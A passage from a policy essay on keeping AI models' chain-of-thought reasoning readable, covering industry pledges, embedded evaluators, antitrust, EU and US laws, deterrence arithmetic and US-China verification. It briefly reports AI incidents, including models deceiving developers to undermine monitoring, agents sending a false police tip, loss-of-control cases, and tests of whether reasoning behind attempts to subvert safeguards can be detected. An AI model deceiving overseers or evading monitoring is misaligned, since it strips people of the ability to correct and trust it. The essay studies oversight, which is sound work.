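| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2 | n/a |

Requiring all five signatures lets any one company block the agreement. If the agreement in the assurance game requires only four, the four signers get 3 each, and the fifth can raise its payoff from 4 to 4.5 by joining. If it requires only three, the signers get 1.5 each while the two outsiders get 3 each, so every company would rather wait for the others to sign.

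It also helps if the pledge lapses when membership falls below the required number. With four adopters in the assurance game, a company that leaves would still get a payoff of 3 if the other three kept the measure. If its departure releases them from the pledge and they drop the measure, it gets 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma too, companies would sign a pledge that took effect only if all five signed, because they would get 2 if everyone signed and lose nothing otherwise. Each could then secretly drop the measure and get 4 until the others found out. Requiring every signature removes the fear of going first but not the temptation to cheat. Even in the assurance game, a company may cheat if it can take enough customers from the companies that comply. Signatories therefore have to disclose enough for their rivals to see that they are keeping the pledge.

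Signing is also weak evidence of good intentions, since the pledge doesn't bind the company until enough rivals have signed. A company that wanted to delay could sign and then argue that a rival's promise was too weak to count. The pledge therefore needs a precise definition of the measure, such as a maximum opaque serial depth calculated by an agreed method. It might also base its threshold on market share instead of the number of companies, since four small developers could sign while the rival they fear most stays out.

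A pledge about architecture can't take full effect on the day the last company signs, because a company that has built its products on looped models needs time to replace them. The pledge could apply only to models whose training starts after that day, but companies that already comply would then compete for months against rivals' older, cheaper models.

An outside organisation can reduce the fear of going first by approaching several companies at once. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The assessment covered the same month for all four, so none of them had to give access alone. METR reported that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But showing one evaluator a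 model's reasoning for a limited exercise is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up an architecture, so the pilot is weak evidence of whether companies would cooperate when the sacrifice is large.

### Anthropic goes first and OpenAI promises to follow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would have ongoing, "employee-like access" and would check whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

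ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to admit evaluators. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too.

If Anthropic had expected to lose heavily by going first, it would have had good reason to make its promise conditional. It may have expected the benefits to its reputation to cover the cost, or cared about more than profit. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is at least $200 million a year each, more than 200 times the estimated wage cost of two outside reviews a year. But the money is for building a new field, and Accenture may be able to sell its services to other AI companies.

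Anthropic kept its promise fairly quickly. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions. METR can object publicly to these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

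Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

METR has close to an employee's access at Anthropic, but it can't see customer data or legally privileged material. By default, it also can't see model architecture, which Anthropic fears could leak. For now, even an evaluator with this much access might be unable to confirm that Anthropic was keeping a promise about latent reasoning.

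OpenAI announced its own programme in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and one of the claims they will assess is that OpenAI could detect reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. This is close to a test of monitorability. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

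These investigations are useful but fall well short of what Altman promised. Thezvi points out that they are short pilots and that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without OpenAI's approval. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

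Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. The published terms support Korbak's main point, though he may not be a neutral critic of his former employer.

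Anthropic also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see. "Employee-like access" is therefore open to interpretation, so two companies can claim to have made the same commitment while letting evaluators in on very different terms. If Anthropic's promise had depended on OpenAI matching it, the two companies would now have to agree on whether a six-week pilot counts as a match.

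Neither arrangement is fully independent, because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. METR's right to complain publicly about redactions gives some protection against this.

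It is also unclear how voluntary OpenAI's programme was. Thezvi writes that nobody was forcing the company to do anything, while ITPro says political pressure forced it to act. California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control. Pressure like this penalises companies for staying out, and they might behave differently once the public loses interest.

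### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six companies made a joint commitment. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they hack into other systems
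- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this work

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The companies signed the Accord together, so none had to go first. But according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the Accord sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It doesn't name the auditors or detail what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers requires a company to keep its models' reasoning readable, so a company could move to latent reasoning and still comply.

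In an assurance game, the lack of penalties would matter less if companies could see one another complying. But PYMNTS points out that the signatories don't have to publish their audit results. If an audit finds that one company's controls don't work, the other five may never learn of it, so the Accord provides little of the reassurance that would help it last. Requiring companies to publish even a short summary of each audit would probably strengthen the agreement more than a small fine would.

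The companies have started to carry out the Accord. Anthropic cited it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI said its assessments supported its commitments under it. On 3 December the administration met the six companies and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but each company can still decide how demanding its standards are.

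### When does cooperation become collusion?

Companies that agree to limit how they compete may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

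Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that lawyers could describe a joint promise to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research covers such a promise only in part. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit had already alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally coordinated to slow development. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the suit claims that this could harm paying subscribers.

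A good safety reason isn't necessarily a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts, cites this case to question whether regulators may weigh other kinds of benefit against harm to competition.

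Transparency measures probably differ in antitrust risk. Publishing monitorability scores gives customers more information, which usually helps competition. Exchanging details of architectures or release dates is riskier because rivals could use them to coordinate their products, so giving such details to an outside reviewer is safer. A joint pass mark for monitorability resembles an industry standard, which can be lawful but may be challenged if it shuts out competitors. A joint promise not to use latent reasoning is riskier still, because rivals would be agreeing to reject a technology that might make their products cheaper.

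Conditional pledges raise the same problem. A company that announces on its own that it will keep its models readable hasn't made an agreement with anyone. If its obligation begins when particular rivals sign, the company takes less commercial risk but more legal risk, because a court could easily see the pledge as an agreement between competitors.

### Do companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked for a waiver from competition law, which *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes as permission for rival labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The two positions are compatible, since those talks appear to concern safety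 cooperation and not a joint slowdown.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Asianet Newsable relays a report that lawmakers have added the proposal to the annual defence bill. The exemption would help companies warn each other about a dangerous failure, but it wouldn't obviously cover a promise to avoid certain architectures.

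Many competition officials doubt that the companies need special treatment. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any leading developer that has a concern.

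Almost everyone on the Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. Companies can already request a business review, in which they describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. In 2014, the department and the FTC also issued general guidance that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. According to Mondaq, that guidance doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

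Guidance is probably enough for disclosure and shared tests. A business review before anyone signs would be a sensible minimum for a joint promise about architecture, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop a customer from suing. Companies that wanted firmer protection would need legislation.

### Would an agreement protect the leaders?

Some critics think the safety argument is a cover for the companies' own interests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether the exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company calling for a slowdown is currently in the lead.

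Karpf's point has some force against an agreement on pace, because a limit on how quickly everyone may improve tends to preserve the current ranking, and the leader gives up least. But a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public. The leader's motive is a reason to let someone else write the rule, but it doesn't determine whether the rule is worth having.

The objection is weaker against most transparency measures. Embedded evaluators give a leading company more work and expose its mistakes, which takes nothing away from small developers. Leading companies could still set the rules for everyone else, a danger that Cohere's Aidan Gomez raised. Mondaq advises companies to assess whether their collaboration would exclude others and to set fair rules for taking part.

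An agreement to keep reasoning readable wouldn't necessarily favour the leaders either. OpenAI already uses recurrent depth in its flagship model and would have to give something up, while a small developer that had never used it would lose nothing immediately. But recurrent depth saves memory, so the developers with the fewest chips might eventually need it most. To address this, the signatories could limit the agreement to models near the frontier, as Redwood Research does in its reporting proposal. Most small developers could then use recurrent depth until their models became nearly as capable as the best.

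## When is law or an international agreement needed?

A company can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, or sign it and later leave. A law removes that choice for every company it covers. If it covers all of a company's rivals, none of them can win customers by openly dropping the measure, so complying no longer puts the company at a disadvantage, though it still bears the costs that don't depend on what rivals do. A law also adds a penalty for cheating, which must outweigh what a company expects to gain by cheating in order to deter it.

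Suppose cheating is worth *G* a year to a company, and inspectors catch it with probability *q*. If they do, the government takes back the gain and adds a fine, *F*. Complying then pays as long as

*F* > *G* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The last part of the formula is the odds of escaping detection. In the prisoner's dilemma with five developers, each company earns $200 million a year when all of them keep the measure, and one that drops it earns $400 million, so a company gains $200 million by cheating. If inspectors catch 40 per cent of cheats and those caught lose that gain, the odds of escaping are three to two and the fine has to exceed $300 million. If cheats could keep the gain after being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million.

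| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest fine that deters, own cost of 3 | Smallest fine that deters, own cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 40% | $300 million | $1.05 billion |
| 80% | $50 million | $175 million |

Doubling the chance of detection from 40 to 80 per cent cuts the necessary fine by five-sixths. Better inspection can therefore let a government rely on moderate fines instead of fines so large that courts might hesitate to impose them. The table also leaves out the customers that a developer takes from its rivals by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, these customers could be worth another $200 million, which would double every figure in the middle column.

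Governments can also pay for transparency. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, Delaney suggests that they could refuse to buy AI systems whose reasoning isn't monitorable enough. The coding company in the earlier example lost $70 million a year by adopting the measure alone, so government contracts that brought in $100 million of profit would more than cover that loss. But a company that doesn't want the contracts can ignore the condition.

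### What existing laws require

European law has the most specific rules about monitorability. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may comply in other ways. However, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties themselves since 2 August 2026. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

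A company that signs the code has to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report includes a general description of the model's architecture and an explanation of how it differs from the company's other models. It also has to cover changes that affect the risks of AI more broadly. The code's examples include a new architecture that makes models materially more capable or efficient and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. Constantin observes that the code therefore requires signatories to give a regulator the reports on monitorability that the position paper requested.

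The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The office also gets at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a company to show only flattering ones. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its best models. If the company is acting in good faith and files a shorter version on time, it can send the full report up to 15 business days late, so finishing the report need not delay a release.

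Confidential filing reduces the competitive disadvantage of disclosure, because a regulator can learn about an architecture without rivals learning about it. But the companies in an assurance game need to know what their rivals are doing, and they can't learn this from a report that only the AI Office reads. A short public statement from the office on whether each developer's models had become harder to monitor would give them some of this information.

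The code sets no minimum level of monitorability. A company must not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, but it sets its own criteria for that judgement. The code is therefore closest to a disclosure commitment with legal force. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

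Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If the EU required readable reasoning and caught 40 per cent of cheats, a fine of that size would be enough to deter cheating at an own cost of 3, but not at 8. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, which could cost a large developer more than the fine.

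California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers also have to report certain incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring and so increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law doesn't require models to be easy to monitor, but its usefulness partly depends on this, because a company whose models are hard to monitor may never notice such a case.

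The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That probably deters a company from failing to publish a report, since everyone would notice and the work costs about $580,000 by the earlier estimate. It does little to deter a false report. If hiding a bad result protects $10 million in profit and the state has a 40 per cent chance of discovering it, the fine would have to exceed $15 million to deter it.

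New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the usual 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers don't necessarily have to repeat the work for each overlapping law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53, which suggests that a single document could cover much of what both require.

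Two bills in Congress would add federal duties, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover some models that companies never release, such as those that can automate AI research. Both bills matter for monitorability because a company may first use a model with unreadable reasoning in its own laboratory.

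None of these rules stops a company from using latent reasoning. Fist and colleagues want companies to share more of the science behind AI progress, and argue that most leading developers in the United States and China already understand it. But they oppose requiring this by law, and would limit mandatory publication to how companies manage risk. This distinction makes sense because rivals can learn much more from an architecture than from a monitorability score.

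Lawmakers who want such scores have to decide how precisely to define them. Davies and Bearman specify what developers should report but not which test they should use, so that companies can adopt better tests and are less able to train their models for a known one. But each company can then pick the test that makes it look best. A regulator could require one common test, replaced every year or two, alongside any others the company prefers.

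### Who is responsible when nobody can read the reasoning?

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. The article opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents of 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

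Suppose the police act on such a tip and an innocent person sues. The model may have invented the accusation to achieve some goal of its own, or mistaken the task for an exercise. Or the customer may have given it badly worded instructions. A readable chain of thought can help a court tell these explanations apart. Without one, the claimant may be unable to show that the developer was careless, even if it was.

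How often victims can prove their case affects a developer's choice of design. Suppose an unreadable model would cause $200 million more harm a year than a readable one, and keeping the model readable would cost its developer $150 million a year. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the readable model. But if victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the unreadable model would add only $50 million to what the developer pays in damages, so the developer would save $100 million by choosing that model.

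Legislators could correct this by making developers pay for the damage their models do, even if no one proves carelessness. A milder rule would have courts presume carelessness when a developer chose a design that left no readable record, unless the developer could show it had been careful. Missing evidence would then count against the developer, and the government wouldn't have to decide which architectures to allow. But either rule works only if the developer can afford to pay. A developer could also satisfy the milder rule with a readable chain of thought that reveals little, so courts would need evidence that the text was informative.

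### When the rival is abroad

Governments may hesitate to require readable reasoning if they expect research to move overseas or foreign companies to overtake their own. The risk depends partly on whether the law applies to models developed in its jurisdiction or to models sold there. A law that binds only domestic developers lets foreign companies offer those developers' customers cheaper models with unreadable reasoning. A law that covers every model sold in its market, as the EU's does, removes that advantage at home but not in export markets.

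The coding company has an own cost of $60 million and a rivalry cost of $90 million. If a law covers the competitors that could take 70 per cent of the customers the company might lose, $27 million of the rivalry cost remains, and the company's total cost is $87 million. A company that earns $400 million in profit in the regulated market will pay that to stay. A company that earns $50 million there would do better to leave, or to sell a readable model in that market and an unreadable one everywhere else. A government can therefore impose an expensive rule on foreign companies if its market is large, but it may lose suppliers if its market is small.

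Rules about sales also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. A foreign developer could use an unreadable model to speed up its research, finish a readable product months early, and then sell it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does cover internally used models, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties apply to running them.

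Whether a country can act alone without falling behind also depends on its developers' lead over their nearest foreign rivals. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a 3x training handicap sets developers back about five months. Developers with an eight-month lead would still be about three months ahead, while those with a three-month lead would fall about two months behind. A 1.2x handicap would set them back only about three weeks, which is probably too little to justify waiting for a treaty.

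### What would an agreement between the United States and China need?

Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, connects Astra's design to the September 2026 talks between the US and China. He fears an AI whose reasoning is hidden could do serious damage before anyone noticed, and he welcomes the plan for a channel to discuss such concerns. He also suggests OpenAI may have preferred a design that gave it less to disclose, but admits this is speculation. OpenAI's publication of Astra's poor monitorability results counts against this suggestion.

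After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. A channel lets each government warn the other about a dangerous failure, but it doesn't oblige either to restrict the models its companies build. It could still help with a later agreement, because two governments that have exchanged accurate reports about accidents have some reason to believe each other about architecture.

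Delaney thinks an agreement would be difficult but possible if both countries come to see chain-of-thought monitoring as important for safety and worth preserving in their own interest. They would then have to agree on what counts as readable, and experts disagree about this in the case of DiffusionGemma. A limit on opaque serial depth would be easier to negotiate than a general ban on latent reasoning, if both countries used the same counting rules.

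They would also have to decide which models the agreement covers. Existing laws mostly decide this by the amount of computing used in training, and Ansari objects that this misses capabilities a model gains while it runs. In his illustration, a model that answers in a single pass might need 10^26 operations of training to reach a capability that a model that reasons at length might reach with only 10^24. A threshold between those numbers would exempt the second model. This is a particular problem for an agreement about reasoning, which might exempt the models that reason most.

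Each country would then need evidence that the other was complying, and the *Verification for International AI Governance* report says political support for an agreement can depend on this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. The verification methods it describes include satellite surveillance. Ordinary cameras can find a data centre and infrared cameras can show that it is running, but neither can show whether its models reason in words.

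Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is running, including checks on whether a chain of thought is monitorable. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. But these ratings assume the company running the model cooperates. He found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to deceive inspectors. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and rated the other two, including monitorability, one step more cautiously.

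The two countries also have different secrets to protect. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can already study those designs. The leading American companies keep their weights private and would have to admit inspectors. An exchange on equal terms could therefore reveal much more about American designs. The United States might accept a check that reveals only a model's depth, but both governments would still need assurance that the Chinese developers' published models were their best ones.

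The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) of verification methods expects simple versions of some technical checks to be available soon. It warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against tampering by a well-resourced state. Even with secure chips, inspectors would need reliable tests, and MIRI says models are improving faster than people's ability to evaluate them. The *Summary* also recommends whistleblower programmes, which seem well suited to checking a model's architecture, since engineers know how many times data pass through its layers. But engineers would take a far greater personal risk by reporting a secret state programme than by reporting an employer to an outside auditor.

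Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that parties that distrust each other can make agreements. They favour policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger they prepare for never appears. Verification research qualifies because companies and regulators can use some of the same tools domestically even if no treaty follows. If governments put off this research until they want a treaty, they may be unable to verify compliance with it.

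The research has to cover more than chips, however. Tamper-proof hardware could show how much computing a data centre used, and perhaps which program it ran, but inspectors would still need a rule for calculating the program's depth and a test of whether the resulting text was informative. An agreement on the total amount of computing could work without either, so research designed to support that kind of agreement might leave inspectors unable to verify that reasoning is readable.

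They also want the United States to extend its AI lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly for leverage in negotiations. A longer lead would give American developers more room to accept a competitive disadvantage. But China might conclude that it needed every efficiency gain to catch up, especially if it were short of chips, and latent designs might be among the easiest gains available. The aims are compatible only if China expects to do better by joining an agreement than by staying out.

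*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends that countries first pass domestic rules that rely on existing technology, while agreeing with each other on registries of AI chips, identity checks for customers who rent computing power, and security standards for hardware. It also recommends that governments fund research into technology that doesn't exist yet before writing laws that depend on it, because rules that nobody can enforce damage a regulator's credibility. On this advice, a government could require reports on monitorability now, but a treaty that relied on tamper-proof chips would be premature.

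### Bringing in countries that stay out

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most leading developers but could still leave a company elsewhere free to offer cheaper, unreadable models. Members could bar such models from their markets. A ban works if the company earns more from those markets than it saves by staying outside the agreement, as with the coding company. It works less well against open models, which anyone can download and run, and not at all against a state that wants unreadable models for its own use.

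Members could also withhold chips from countries outside the agreement. Suppose one such country has a quarter of the computing power of the members' leading developer, and latent reasoning makes each chip three times as productive. Its developers then have the equivalent of three-quarters of the leader's computing power, so they remain behind. If latent reasoning makes each chip ten times as productive, they have the equivalent of two and a half times the leader's computing power. Withholding chips can therefore offset a moderate handicap for members but not a large one. It also gives the outsider a stronger reason to develop efficient designs and make its own chips.

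A threat to cut off chip supplies has little effect on a country that already can't buy the best chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it could instead offer China access as a reward for joining an agreement. A country could take the chips and later leave, but delivering them in stages, with each shipment conditional on recent inspections, would limit how much it could gain by doing so.

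Members could also share benefits that are harder to turn against them, such as monitoring software, safety research and early access to readable models. These would reward an outsider for joining and reduce what it would lose by doing so. As in the game with five developers, the members might gain more from the outsider's joining than it would lose, so they could pay for this help and still be better off. But a government that expects AI to determine its military position may refuse any economic offer.

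### When the cost is too high for any agreement

Delaney guesses, without giving a calculation, that latent reasoning would "probably just win out" if readable reasoning carried an efficiency penalty of more than about 3x. The figure is plausible for companies that could leave an agreement at will, since the resulting delay of five months is about three times as long as the best model usually stays in the lead. A law with frequent inspections could keep reasoning readable in one country despite a larger penalty, provided that country's developers were far enough ahead of foreign rivals.

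If he and the median guess of 10x in his poll are both right, any agreement will eventually fail. It might still last several years while the gain is small. He is unsure whether that would be worth it.

The case for trying to reach an agreement is that people would keep some insight into how models think for a few more years. Researchers could study these better-understood models, use them for important safety work, or run them under close supervision. They would also have more time to develop other methods of oversight. This argument is stronger if the most dangerous period comes soon, and weaker if the agreement would collapse just as models became capable of great harm.

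Delaney worries that a temporary agreement could make the eventual change more dangerous. If it broke down, companies would rush to apply all their accumulated computing power to designs they had been unable to use. A 10x gain in efficiency equals about ten months of ordinary progress. Much of that gain might then arrive in a single generation of models, whose reasoning would also be harder to read. Without the agreement, it might have arrived in several steps, and people could have adjusted after each one.

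The jump might be smaller than this suggests. Engineers improve a design by building large versions of it, so after years of a ban they would know less about how to make latent models work well. Their first attempts might capture only part of the gain. But if the agreement allowed small experiments, they could solve many of the problems during the ban and be ready to scale up quickly.

An agreement could include a plan for phasing out its limit on depth. For example, once members decided the limit was no longer worth keeping, they could let the maximum depth double every six months. It would then take two years to reach 16 times the original limit, and inspectors could measure monitorability at each stage. Members could also require companies to report the results of small experiments with latent designs, so that governments would have some idea how large a jump to expect. But a gradual exit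 only works if companies wait for it, and they might not if the agreement was already collapsing.

Reducing the competitive disadvantage of transparency would avoid much of this dilemma. Research helps an agreement only if it narrows the efficiency gap between readable and unreadable models. If unreadable models are three times as efficient, a discovery that doubles the efficiency of both kinds leaves that ratio unchanged.

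Some of this work concerns damage that developers do by accident when they train models that still reason in text. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers and experimentally tests a framework for predicting which rewards will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers hope it could become the basis for an industry-wide approach. In October 2026, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reported early progress against a different cause, rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants. If methods like these prove reliable, a law could forbid only the harmful kinds of training, which would reduce the cost to companies.

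Delaney cites DeepSeek's considerable effort to make R1's reasoning readable as a sign that developers can influence how readable the reasoning is. He also mentions paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training and having it continue from the paraphrase, so that it can't come to rely on strange private phrases. Both measures would help with a model that still writes out its reasoning, but they don't remove the advantage of a design that carries thousands of numbers from one step to the next. The largest guesses about the tax are based on that advantage.

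Better ways to read a model's internal states could remove the need for a written chain of thought. Delaney wants researchers to work on this in case latent reasoning takes over. If people could understand those states as well as they understand text, a company could adopt the more efficient latent design and remain just as transparent, so the competitive disadvantage of readable reasoning would hardly matter.

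Inspectors would need to know that these methods were accurate before relying on them. Researchers could deliberately train latent models to have a hidden aim, then count how often an independent team found it using these methods. Success on small models wouldn't guarantee success on much larger ones, so the tests would have to continue as models grew. A government that permitted latent reasoning before the methods were shown to be accurate would be betting that they would improve in time. By the time it found out whether they had, companies might have built most of their products on the new designs.
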